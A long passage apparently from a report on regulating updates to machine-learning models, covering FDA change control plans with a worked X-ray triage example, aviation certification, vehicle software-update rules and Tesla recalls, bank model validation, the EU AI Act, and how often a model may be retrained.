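The final scheme is narrower than the 2019 proposal, in which the FDA suggested that a plan might let software move from spotting early signs of a disease to helping doctors make a definite diagnosis, or be used for a new group of patients. Section 515C requires every planned change to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also expects that most changes to the patients or conditions a device is approved for will be too hard to judge in advance.

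### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. For each change, the maker states how often it expects to make it, whether software or a person will implement it, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will carry out and check each change. Its four components are managing the data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance, and releasing the update. The FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps prevent bio-creep. If a version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and not release the version.

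The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then of all the changes together, because changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, retraining the X-ray model might improve its results on the old scanners, and adding images from a new scanner might improve its results on that scanner, but training on both sets of images at once could make the model do worse on the old scanners.

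The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a problem with the plan can't be resolved, the maker can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Changing an approved plan generally requires another submission.

Section 515C also limits how changes carry over from one product to the next. Many makers use the 510(k) route, showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA clears a modified version in a later submission, that version can become the reference for other products, so products could still decline slowly over generations.

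### Changes that fit and changes that don't

The FDA considers three types of change generally suitable for approval in advance: better performance from retraining, new sources of input such as another scanner, and limited changes in use, such as support for a subgroup of the patients already covered. Its guidance includes examples of hypothetical devices to show which changes qualify and which do not.

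| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original's | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
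| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |

The feeding-tube software works much like the X-ray model, moving suspicious images up a radiologist's queue. In the FDA's example, the maker retrains it to find collapsed lungs and gets the same sensitivity and specificity as for feeding tubes. The maker still needs to file a new submission because the plan didn't include that function.

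The ventilator example shows that a maker must follow the agreed method even when the change itself is permitted. Similarly, if an X-ray maker's plan promised CT confirmation, the maker couldn't use one radiologist's opinion instead just because CT results were arriving too slowly. According to the FDA, departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which could lead to seizure of the product or a court order against the maker.

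The FDA allows automatic changes in principle. It says it will consider them case by case, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what an automatic update may do. It calls such updates "continuous learning", but its definition covers any change that software puts into use automatically, so monthly retraining with an automatic test would count.

A plan can also allow changes at individual sites if it explains which local conditions justify them. In the ventilator example, the maker installs a retrained model only at the sites where it applies. For the X-ray network, the local score corrections suggested earlier would be easier to justify than four separately trained models, because the maker could state the largest permitted correction and test it in advance.

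### A plan for the X-ray model

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training or tuning data. With four hospitals, the maker could train on images from two and test on images from the other two. Each pair provides about 240 positive cases a year.

| Item | Rule in the plan |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining at most once a year, and adding scanners that meet a stated specification. People approve each release, and all four hospitals get the same version |
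| Retraining data | Images of standing adults from the two training hospitals, with the diagnosis confirmed by CT or two radiologists |
| Test data | A year of consecutive images from the two test hospitals, new for each release and kept from the engineers |
| Limit of loss | Sensitivity no more than five points below the original version's or the latest version's |
| False alarms | At most 12% of non-urgent images flagged |
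| New scanner | At least 80% sensitivity on that scanner, shown on about 83 positive cases. Until then its images go to the ordinary queue |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version within a day if the CUSUM of missed cases exceeds 4 or the radiology lead orders it |
| Notice to users | Two weeks before release, a note with the old and new results and any known weaknesses. The version number appears beside every flag |

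The plan excludes children, bedside images, new findings and any use in which no radiologist reads the image. The maker could ask the FDA to approve these later, but each would need its own evidence.

The limit of loss works like the paired comparison described earlier. Both versions process the same 240 positive images. Suppose they disagree on 24, a disagreement rate of 10%. The standard error of the difference in sensitivity is √(0.10 / 240), or about 2.0 points, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives an allowance for chance of 3.4 points. The new version passes if its observed loss plus this allowance is below five points:

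- If only the new version flags 11 of the 24 and only the original flags 13, the loss is 2 ÷ 240, or 0.8 points. Adding 3.4 gives 4.2, so the new version passes.
- If the split is 9 to 15, the loss is 2.5 points. Adding 3.4 gives 5.9, so the new version fails, although the observed loss is only half the permitted margin.

A new version that is as good as the original has about a 79% chance of passing this comparison, and one exactly five points worse has a 5% chance. The plan should also limit the number of releases, because with three releases the chance of approving at least one version that much worse could reach 14%. Keeping that chance at 5% would take about 353 positive cases per test, so the maker could release a version only once every 18 months.

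The 12% limit on false alarms keeps the workload manageable. At that rate, the model would raise about 127 flags a month, 91 false and 36 correct, which is below the 141 at which the network starts looking for a fault.

After each release, staff should restart the CUSUM at zero so that misses by the old version don't count against the new one. They also need to know that if they return to the previous version, images from any scanner that only the new version supports go back to the ordinary queue.

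### What the plan saves

| Work | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the permitted data, test and limits | Before each submission | Once, before the device is authorised |
| FDA review of the method | At each submission | Once, with the device |
| Collecting and labelling images | For each version | For each version |
| Training, testing and keeping records | For each version | For each version |
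| Filing a submission and waiting for a decision | For each significant change | Only for changes outside the plan |
| Updating the instructions and telling users | For each version | For each version |

The maker does the first two jobs earlier and avoids most later submissions, but still does the same testing. Collecting a year of images and waiting two more months for labels will probably delay an X-ray release more than the paperwork does.

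Writing the plan also takes time. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* that lawyers at a conference in May 2025 warned companies not to underestimate the work. A maker that expects to update its product once in five years might do better to file an ordinary submission when it has a new version. A plan is more useful for a maker that expects several similar updates and can already describe how it will test them.

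### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, the first from the third quarter of 2023, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Most of the study period came before the final guidance, so the share may rise as more makers design products with a plan in mind.

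The researchers also checked which parts of each plan were public. A list of modifications was available for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA may still have seen the missing items, since a public summary can leave out parts of a submission. But a hospital can't judge whether the maker's tests reflect its own patients if it can't see the protocol.

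Among the plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. A radiologist might never reread the instructions for a product she uses every day, so the X-ray plan uses a note and a version number on the screen.

Eglovitch reports that the researchers called the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity. They found that makers with different levels of experience could get plans authorised, and concluded that an unidentified barrier remained. That barrier may be the cost of preparing a plan, or many makers may have too few new labelled cases to retrain their models often.

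These figures don't show whether any authorised device learns in use, because a plan may cover only updates that people release. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. That description is too broad if it includes automated insulin pumps, but those pumps make only narrow adjustments, which don't show that the FDA would accept an image-reading network that changes millions of parameters overnight.

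### Plans in the UK and Japan

Japan has had a legal route for planned changes, known as IDATEN, since September 2020. The authorities confirm a change plan, and the maker then notifies them of each planned change instead of applying for another approval. Under an American plan, the maker mainly documents the change in its own quality system.

The UK has moved more slowly. In 2023 its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five guiding principles for change plans. The principles encourage makers to keep plans specific and base them on evidence and risk. They did not by themselves create a legal route like the American or Japanese one.

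### Planning or monitoring

Soon after the FDA's 2019 proposal, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and I. Glenn Cohen criticised the emphasis on planning in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019). They describe an "update problem", in which a regulator must decide whether to authorise only the version it reviewed or let the algorithm keep adapting. They argue that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on plans for future changes. Their concern is whether a system works reliably on new data and treats similar patients similarly.

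Experience with fixed models supports part of their argument. Locking the Epic sepsis model did not make it accurate in Michigan, and a change plan would not have revealed the problem if Epic had never proposed a change. A plan also can't include a test for the effects of a disease that hasn't appeared yet, such as COVID-19 in early 2019.

But monitoring finds a bad version only after it has been used on patients. If an update lowered the X-ray model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the CUSUM would take about five months to raise an alarm, including the label delay, and the network would miss about 20 extra urgent cases in that time. The comparison in the example plan would almost certainly stop such a version before release. The maker chooses when to release an update, so it has little excuse for testing it on patients first.

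The two approaches are easy to combine, and the FDA has done so at least partly. It proposed monitoring in 2019, and in its 2024 guidance it asks makers to describe their surveillance after release. However, one of its sample questions for makers is whether they have a monitoring plan and, if not, why they don't need one, so it doesn't treat such a plan as essential for every device. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) quotes FDA officials who say it is increasingly evident that AI performance should be monitored where the product is used.

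Others worry that too much monitoring would waste effort. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank paper (Coleman, 2025), proposes extra surveillance only for AI devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm. Ordinary safety procedures for medical devices would cover the rest. This would spare hospitals from monitoring low-risk software, but which devices get extra surveillance depends heavily on how "unpredictable" is defined. If it means only that the same input can give different outputs, the proposal would leave out a fixed X-ray model whose sensitivity falls when the hospital changes a scanner.

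Some in the industry would prefer less review before sale. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the FDA recently refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from 510(k) review, and interprets the refusal as support for change plans. Keeping the review seems the better choice for the X-ray network, because with only 40 positive cases a month, monitoring is too slow to replace a test before release.

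### What patients are owed when a device changes

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2023), Joshua Hatherley and Robert Sparrow examine the ethics of devices whose performance varies over time and between places. Two patients with equally severe collapsed lungs might get different priority because one had her X-ray a week later or at another hospital, and neither would know which version of the model had processed her image.

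One reply is that medical care already varies. Hospitals have different doctors and scanners, and a patient treated after a new drug appears may do better than one treated before. Keeping every hospital on an old version would make care more equal but could deny everyone a better model. The objection is more convincing when a maker knowingly accepts worse results at one hospital or for one group to get a better average. A plan can address this by setting separate performance minimums for such hospitals or groups, like the one for the new scanner in the X-ray plan.

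Consent is harder, because doctors can't explain every update to every patient, and most patients wouldn't want them to. It would be more practical for hospitals to tell patients in general terms that the software changes, and to record which version they used for each patient, so that a patient whose care went wrong could find out what had happened. If the model learned in use, hospitals would also have to decide whether to tell patients that their cases were training it.

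An update may also reveal earlier mistakes. The FDA asks makers whether they will run old patient data through the new version and tell patients when a difference matters clinically. The maker of the X-ray model has little reason to do this routinely, because a radiologist has already read every image. If a hospital used a product to send patients home without a radiologist's reading, a new version might find disease that nobody had seen, and the hospital would have a strong duty to contact those patients.

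### Generative devices and models from suppliers

A change plan works best when the maker controls the change, which isn't the case for the X-ray notes because they depend on a supplier's language model.

In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 on generative AI devices, the FDA asks how the rules before and after approval should apply when a device maker does not control the underlying model, according to the National Law Review (2026). The agency suggests that monitoring might have to cover the supplier's model as well as the maker's own product, and considers how to divide responsibility between the companies. It might also match its requirements to the clinical importance of the output and the product's autonomy. The paper is not draft guidance and creates no new requirements. The public can comment until 19 October 2026.

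A plan for the X-ray notes could allow the maker to move from one pinned version to the next after testing both on the 500 private cases described earlier, if the supplier kept both versions available long enough. The plan wouldn't cover an unannounced change to the serving software, because the maker couldn't test the change before doctors received the new notes. For that, the maker would still have to rely on its contract with the supplier and its own scheduled tests.

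The FDA's interest in monitoring raises the question of whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review describes monitoring in proportion to risk, but not a specific exchange of this kind. The X-ray model illustrates the harm such an exchange might do.

If the FDA accepted a test with 100 positive cases instead of 283, and the model passed by flagging at least 88, the network could collect the cases in two and a half months instead of seven. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would still have an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of approving a model with a sensitivity of 85% would rise from 5% to about 25%. If that weaker model were approved, the CUSUM would take an average of twelve months to detect the shortfall, and the network would miss about 24 more urgent cases in that time than with a model of the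 expected sensitivity.

The smaller test would be a poor choice for the X-ray model because monitoring would be too slow to correct a mistaken approval, even though hospitals would get the model four and a half months earlier. The test would still stop most very bad models, since one with a sensitivity of 80% would pass less than 3% of the time.

The trade might be better for the notes, because a radiologist who checks each one against the image can spot an invented finding within minutes, and the hospital can switch the feature off the same day. But this monitoring depends on radiologists checking carefully even after hundreds of correct notes. A hospital could test whether they do by occasionally inserting a known error into a practice note and recording how many radiologists find it.

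## Model changes in aviation, road vehicles, banking and EU law

Other industries face the same decision as the maker of the X-ray model, but their regulators treat it differently. Aviation authorities want safety assurance for each new version before it flies. Vehicle rules mainly cover how a carmaker controls its updates, while bank supervisors focus on whether independent staff check the models. Under the EU's AI Act, the treatment of a change depends largely on whether the maker planned it in advance.

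### The FAA's case-by-case approvals

The FAA applies its existing regulations to machine learning as far as it can. Designers must show that an aircraft system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. Each retrained version needs its own safety assurance. The aircraft's continuous operational safety programme includes monitoring the version in service, and also covers conditions that the designer did not originally consider.

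Engineers grade aircraft software by the harm a failure could do. Level A covers catastrophic failures, B hazardous ones, C major ones, D minor ones, and E those with no effect on safety. The FAA wants companies to gain experience with AI at the lower levels first.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The function is only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA the test results and a description of the network, its operating domain and its training. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded the method in an issue paper, a type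 of document the FAA uses to settle new questions in individual projects.

This was a convenient first case because the older algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any flight, so Collins could test a retrained network on a huge number of cases without waiting for labels. The X-ray maker has no such algorithm and must wait for diagnoses.

Code coverage, a standard measure in software testing, is of little use for neural networks. In conventional software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code could contain a fault. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input uses all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage without showing whether the network gives the right answer for any other input.

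In July 2024, the FAA estimated that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years. It expected research on assurance for systems that learn in operation to remain at the earliest stage for more than three years, and gave that work a lower priority.

The FAA is also studying whether a separate program could monitor a model's output and switch to a backup when the output crosses a limit, much like the fixed check on the X-ray model. The agency asks why designers don't use the backup all the time if it is guaranteed to be safe. A good answer might be that the backup is inefficient, for example because it always leaves more distance between aircraft than necessary.

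### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance instead of individual projects. Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (2024) is not binding, but it gives companies an idea of the evidence they will need for approval. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that can act automatically while a person supervises and can override them (Level 2).

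Conventional development assurance looks for errors in requirements, design and code. EASA adds *learning assurance*, which looks for errors in the data and training. The developer has to show that the finished model meets its requirements, works on data it has not seen and remains reliable when its inputs vary. The main steps are:

1. *Define the operating domain.* For a camera system, the developer might specify ranges of brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, as well as weather and altitude.
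2. *Prepare the data.* The data must cover that domain. The developer divides them into independent sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. *Train and verify the model.* This usually happens on powerful computers on the ground.
4. *Convert the model and verify it again.* The version that runs on the aircraft's smaller computer may give slightly different results.
5. *Check the requirements.* The developer tests the finished component against what the aircraft needs it to do.

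A retrained model would have to go through at least the last three steps again. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the earlier approval also does not automatically carry over when the computer on the aircraft changes, even if the parameters stay the same, so the company must analyse the effects of the change to decide which parts of the assurance to repeat.

EASA encourages companies to automate much of the work of building and testing models, but wants strict version control so that only tested and approved models go into use. It also expects companies to check recorded data for drift. This process resembles the periodic updating of the X-ray model, and a person or company is still responsible for each release.

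### Why EASA excludes the most critical functions

Under Issue 02, EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. EASA cites limited operating experience and a lack of mature methods, and plans to revisit the limits.

The rule of three shows how hard it would be to replace those methods with flight testing. Guidance for large aircraft gives the maximum rates below for the three most serious kinds of failure. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

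| Kind of failure | Maximum rate | Failure-free flying needed for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (level C) | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 1 year |
| Hazardous (level B) | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 100 years |
| Catastrophic (level A) | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 10,000 years |

Aviation engineers rely heavily on tracing code to requirements to show that conventional software is safe, and have never tried to prove its safety by testing alone. Neural networks can't be traced this way, so engineers lose an important source of evidence where testing is least able to replace it. As with self-driving cars, frequent updates would make the problem worse.

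The abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Learning in flight under European proposals

Issue 02 defines *online learning* as learning that continues while the model is in operation, but this does not mean that EASA is ready to approve such models. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the agency's initial position as limited to offline supervised learning, in which engineers train the model on labelled data and freeze it before use. Issue 02 is slightly broader, since it also includes some unsupervised learning.

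EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. According to the blog 120magl, the first proposal excludes online learning and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. This summary is second-hand, so a company should check the proposal's scope clause, DS.AI.010. If the summary is right, the proposal is less restrictive than Issue 02, which also excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous.

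On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, the last of which can operate with remote human supervision or none. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in operation, and neither reinforcement learning nor Level 3 operation implies it. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before it flies, and a Level 3 system can act unsupervised with fixed parameters.

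mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, describes two proposals that would affect the evidence for new versions. Companies could collect experience by running a system in shadow operation. If a system clearly made flying safer overall, EASA could also lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The second proposal addresses a real problem, since rules that consider only the harm a system might cause can keep a useful one out of aircraft. But a company would need convincing evidence of the benefit before it could justify asking for less evidence of safety.

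The industry's own standard, which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also late. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft, says the first issue is limited to supervised offline learning, which prevents online learning. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

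The draft standard and Issue 02 of EASA's guidance both allow aircraft software up to level C, but they differ on air traffic software. That software has a separate scale, on which level 1 is the most critical. The draft allows level 2, while Issue 02 excludes it. A company could therefore follow the draft standard and still not have its application accepted by EASA.

EASA also expects authorities to keep asking questions after approval. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking how a company will detect and manage declining performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour. It recommends that the amount of evidence depend on both the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it would need approval if staff used the output unchecked.

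### Software updates in road vehicles

Many countries outside North America approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156, which UNECE's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in 2020, extends this system to software updates. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

A carmaker needs a certified system for managing software updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the carmaker must identify the vehicles it will affect, check that it is compatible with their hardware and other software, and assess whether it changes anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the carmaker must get that approval extended or obtain a new one before releasing the update. A retrained model for automatic lane keeping may well require this step, though an update to the music player usually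 wouldn't.

For over-the-air updates, the maker must also protect the update from tampering, tell the driver about it and make sure the vehicle has enough power to finish. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The vehicle must prevent driving during an update if driving would be dangerous.

Regulation 156 sets no minimum accuracy for a retrained model. Other regulations set performance requirements for particular functions, such as braking or lane keeping. UNECE has been developing rules for automated driving systems in general, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and in-service monitoring.

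Regulation 156 doesn't specifically ban learning in use either, but it requires makers to keep track of the software versions relevant to approval, and of data that can confirm a version is genuine. If a million cars each adjusted their own driving model every night, the maker could record the million new versions but couldn't realistically assess how each one affected the vehicle's approval.

In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally don't need permission from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before releasing an update. If they find a safety defect, they have to report it and carry out a recall, even if they can repair every car over the air.

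### Two Tesla recalls

On 23 October 2021, Tesla released a new version of its Full Self-Driving beta, driver-assistance software that it was testing with a limited group of customers. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two computer chips, which disrupted the neural networks processing the camera images. The networks' estimates of other vehicles' speed could then be wrong.

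Tesla stopped the release, returned cars to the previous version, and began sending out a corrected one within about two days. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles. By 29 October, more than 99.8% of them had the correction, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the fault.

The rollback worked well because drivers noticed the fault immediately, the previous version was still suitable, and the company could update almost every car remotely. But the cars had already been braking unexpectedly on public roads, and the rollback would have come too late to prevent a crash. A test that included the chips as well as the neural networks might have found the fault earlier.

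A later recall shows that a maker can distribute an update quickly without knowing whether it solves the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles because the controls in its Autopilot driver-assistance system might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added warnings and checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. A driver can report false braking the same day, but it takes much longer to find out whether extra warnings prevent rare crashes.

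### Recalibrating and redeveloping bank models

Banks use models to predict loan defaults, detect fraud and calculate how much capital to hold against losses. Supervisors use the term *model risk* for the danger that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it.

A bank can *recalibrate* a model, adjusting it to recent results while keeping its basic design, or *redevelop* it, which may involve new data, new variables or a different type of model. Even recalibration can change decisions about individual customers.

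Suppose a model gives a typical borrower a 2% risk of default, but 3% of such borrowers default. The bank can correct this by raising the intercept a in the calibration line by 0.42. An applicant whose predicted risk was 4% is now at 5.9%. If the bank refuses anyone above 5%, it will now refuse this applicant, whom it would have approved before the recalibration.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance that called for banks to validate material changes to their models, however they made them. It said the validators should be people who had not developed the model and did not depend on its results, with enough authority to challenge it. When a bank adjusted a model, the guidance recommended comparing the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted version with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better,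 the bank would probably need to change it further or completely redesign it before replacing the original.

US supervisors have since started to revise this approach. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate every model each year. A bank should check which guidance its supervisor applies rather than rely on the 2011 text alone.

In the UK, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models for calculating capital. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the remaining risk. They do not forbid a model from recalibrating itself, but such a model still needs monitoring and independent validation. To avoid bio-creep, where small losses in performance add up over many updates, the bank needs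 to compare the current model with both yesterday's version and the last version that independent staff validated.

Under thresholds set in 2014, EU rules treat a change to a bank's credit-risk model as material, and require the supervisor's permission, if it reduces the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit by at least 1.5%, or those covered by that model by at least 15%. Risk-weighted assets are loans and other assets adjusted for risk, and they determine how much capital the bank needs. The thresholds apply to reductions because a bank has an incentive to adopt a model that lets it hold less capital. Some changes to the method need permission whatever their size.

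Automatic recalibration suits some bank models much better than others. A fraud model may get useful labels within weeks, when customers dispute payments. For a model that predicts default within a year, complete results take a year to arrive, so nightly recalibration would mostly fit the model more closely to old economic conditions. Its training data also lack repayment results for applicants the bank refused, so if the model wrongly rejects a group of applicants, the bank may never get the data that would correct the mistake.

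### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many industries, but most of its duties about changes apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in certain products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Depending on the type of system, either the provider or an independent body checks compliance.

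Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system with a substantial modification needs a new assessment. A hospital or other company that makes the modification can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained the X-ray model on its own patients would therefore need to check whether it had become legally responsible for the result.

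Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Writing only that the model would "improve with use" would determine almost nothing in advance. The rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

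Article 15(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. For example, a lender could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would narrowly reject, to learn whether they repay. That would cost the lender some money, but without those results it would struggle to show that the loop was under control.

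These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly, so an update could bring an old model under them for the first time. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

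Aircraft and road vehicles mostly stay under their own safety laws, which must take account of the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. That section includes the duty on feedback loops but not Article 43(4), so an aircraft maker can't assume that changes planned in advance will be exempt from a new approval.

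### Why the rules differ

| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Banking | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a change? | Any new version of the model. A new computer needs an analysis of its effects | Under Regulation 156, any software update. Those affecting the vehicle's approval need further steps | Any adjustment, with more checks for material ones | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
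| Who tests it? | The developer, with review by the authority | The carmaker. An approval authority reviews relevant updates, but not in the US | The bank, including staff independent of the developers | The provider, sometimes with an independent body |
| What evidence is due? | Safety assurance of the data, training and finished system | Proof of compatibility, secure installation and continued compliance | Validation, monitoring and comparison with actual results | A new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
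| Is learning in use allowed? | The FAA treats it as research, and the draft industry standard excludes it | Regulation 156 does not ban it, but tracking and assessing every version makes it difficult | Yes in principle, with monitoring and validation | Yes, with control of feedback loops. Changes determined in advance need no new assessment |

Aviation is cautious largely because one fault in a flight-control system could kill hundreds of people, and nobody can pause a flight while engineers restore the old version. A faulty credit model can also do great damage, by refusing thousands of people a loan or leaving a bank short of capital, but the bank usually has time to correct the model and reconsider the refusals. However, even if the bank restores its old model in an afternoon, it can still be left with thousands of mortgages that the faulty one approved.

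Feedback speed varies as much within each industry as between industries. Tesla learned about false braking in hours, but a problem that appears only in rare crashes takes months or years to detect. Banks see some fraud within weeks but wait a year or more to see which loans default. An aircraft can measure its fuel use on every flight, while its collision-avoidance system may hardly ever face a real emergency. Regulators could therefore reasonably allow a fuel model to change more often than a collision-avoidance model, even on the same aircraft.

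These factors don't explain every difference in the rules. A carmaker may need approval for an update in Germany but not for the same update in the United States, although cars can kill people in both countries. The difference comes from older vehicle regulations, which require approval before sale in Germany and rely on self-certification and recalls in the United States. The AI Act uses the same definition of a substantial modification for a credit model and a medical device, although their errors cause different kinds of harm and take different amounts of time to discover.

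## Choosing how often a model may change

The rules for aircraft, vehicles and banks govern how a company changes a model, but mostly let the company decide how often. For the X-ray model, the speed of drift determines how long the network can keep using one version, and the maker can justify the next only once it has enough labelled cases.

### Five estimates to make first

The maker should work through these in order:

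1. *Speed of drift.* Train a model on an old part of the archive and test it on each later quarter. A single quarter has only 120 positive cases, too few to reveal a fall of one point in sensitivity. Eight quarters together show the average rate of decline with a standard error of about 0.4 points a quarter.
2. *Supply of labelled cases.* The network confirms 480 positives a year. A case used to test a version can't also train that version, although it can help train the next one.
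3. *Label delay.* Diagnoses take two months, so the newest usable images are always two months old.
4. *Harm of an undetected bad version.* If an update costs five points of sensitivity, the hospitals need about 253 positive cases to detect it. The model misses 5% more of those cases, or about 13 patients, and another four during the wait for labels.
5. *Rollback.* The hospitals can restore the previous version within a day, which protects later patients but not those who have already waited too long.

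Suppose the archive shows that sensitivity falls by one percentage point a quarter. A model that starts at 90% falls to the network's minimum of 85% after 15 months, so it needs an update before then. The supply of cases and the label delay limit how quickly the maker can test that update. The possible harm and the ease of rollback determine how strict the test should be.

### How many updates the evidence can support

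A paired test with a five-point margin requires at least 99 positive cases. Yearly updates would therefore use 99 of the 480 available cases, quarterly updates would use 396, and monthly updates would need 1,188. The network can't supply enough new cases for monthly updates, even if training costs little.

Quarterly updates fit only if the maker ignores the effect of repeated testing. The third column of the table below uses a Bonferroni correction to keep the chance over the year of approving any version that is five points worse at 5%. The last column also allows for a bad version that disagrees with the old one on 9% of cases, which raises the requirement for a single test to 172.

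| Updates a year | No correction | With correction | With correction and more disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 172 |
| 2 | 198 | 252 | 448 |
| 3 | 297 | 426 | 765 |
| 4 | 396 | 612 | 1,108 |
| 12 | 1,188 | 2,328 | about 4,300 |

On the most cautious assumptions, the network can support two updates a year. Reusing one test set would allow more updates, but the set would gradually stop representing the hospitals' current patients and scanners, whose changes are the reason for updating.

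### Missed cases under each schedule

Even at 90% sensitivity, the model misses 48 urgent cases a year. The next table shows how many more it would miss if sensitivity fell by one percentage point a quarter and each update fully restored it.

| Schedule | Average loss of sensitivity | Extra missed cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly updates | 0.5 points | 2.4 |
| Two updates a year | 1 point | 4.8 |
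| Yearly updates | 2 points | 9.6 |
| No updates, first year | 2 points | 9.6 |
| No updates, second year | 6 points | 29 |

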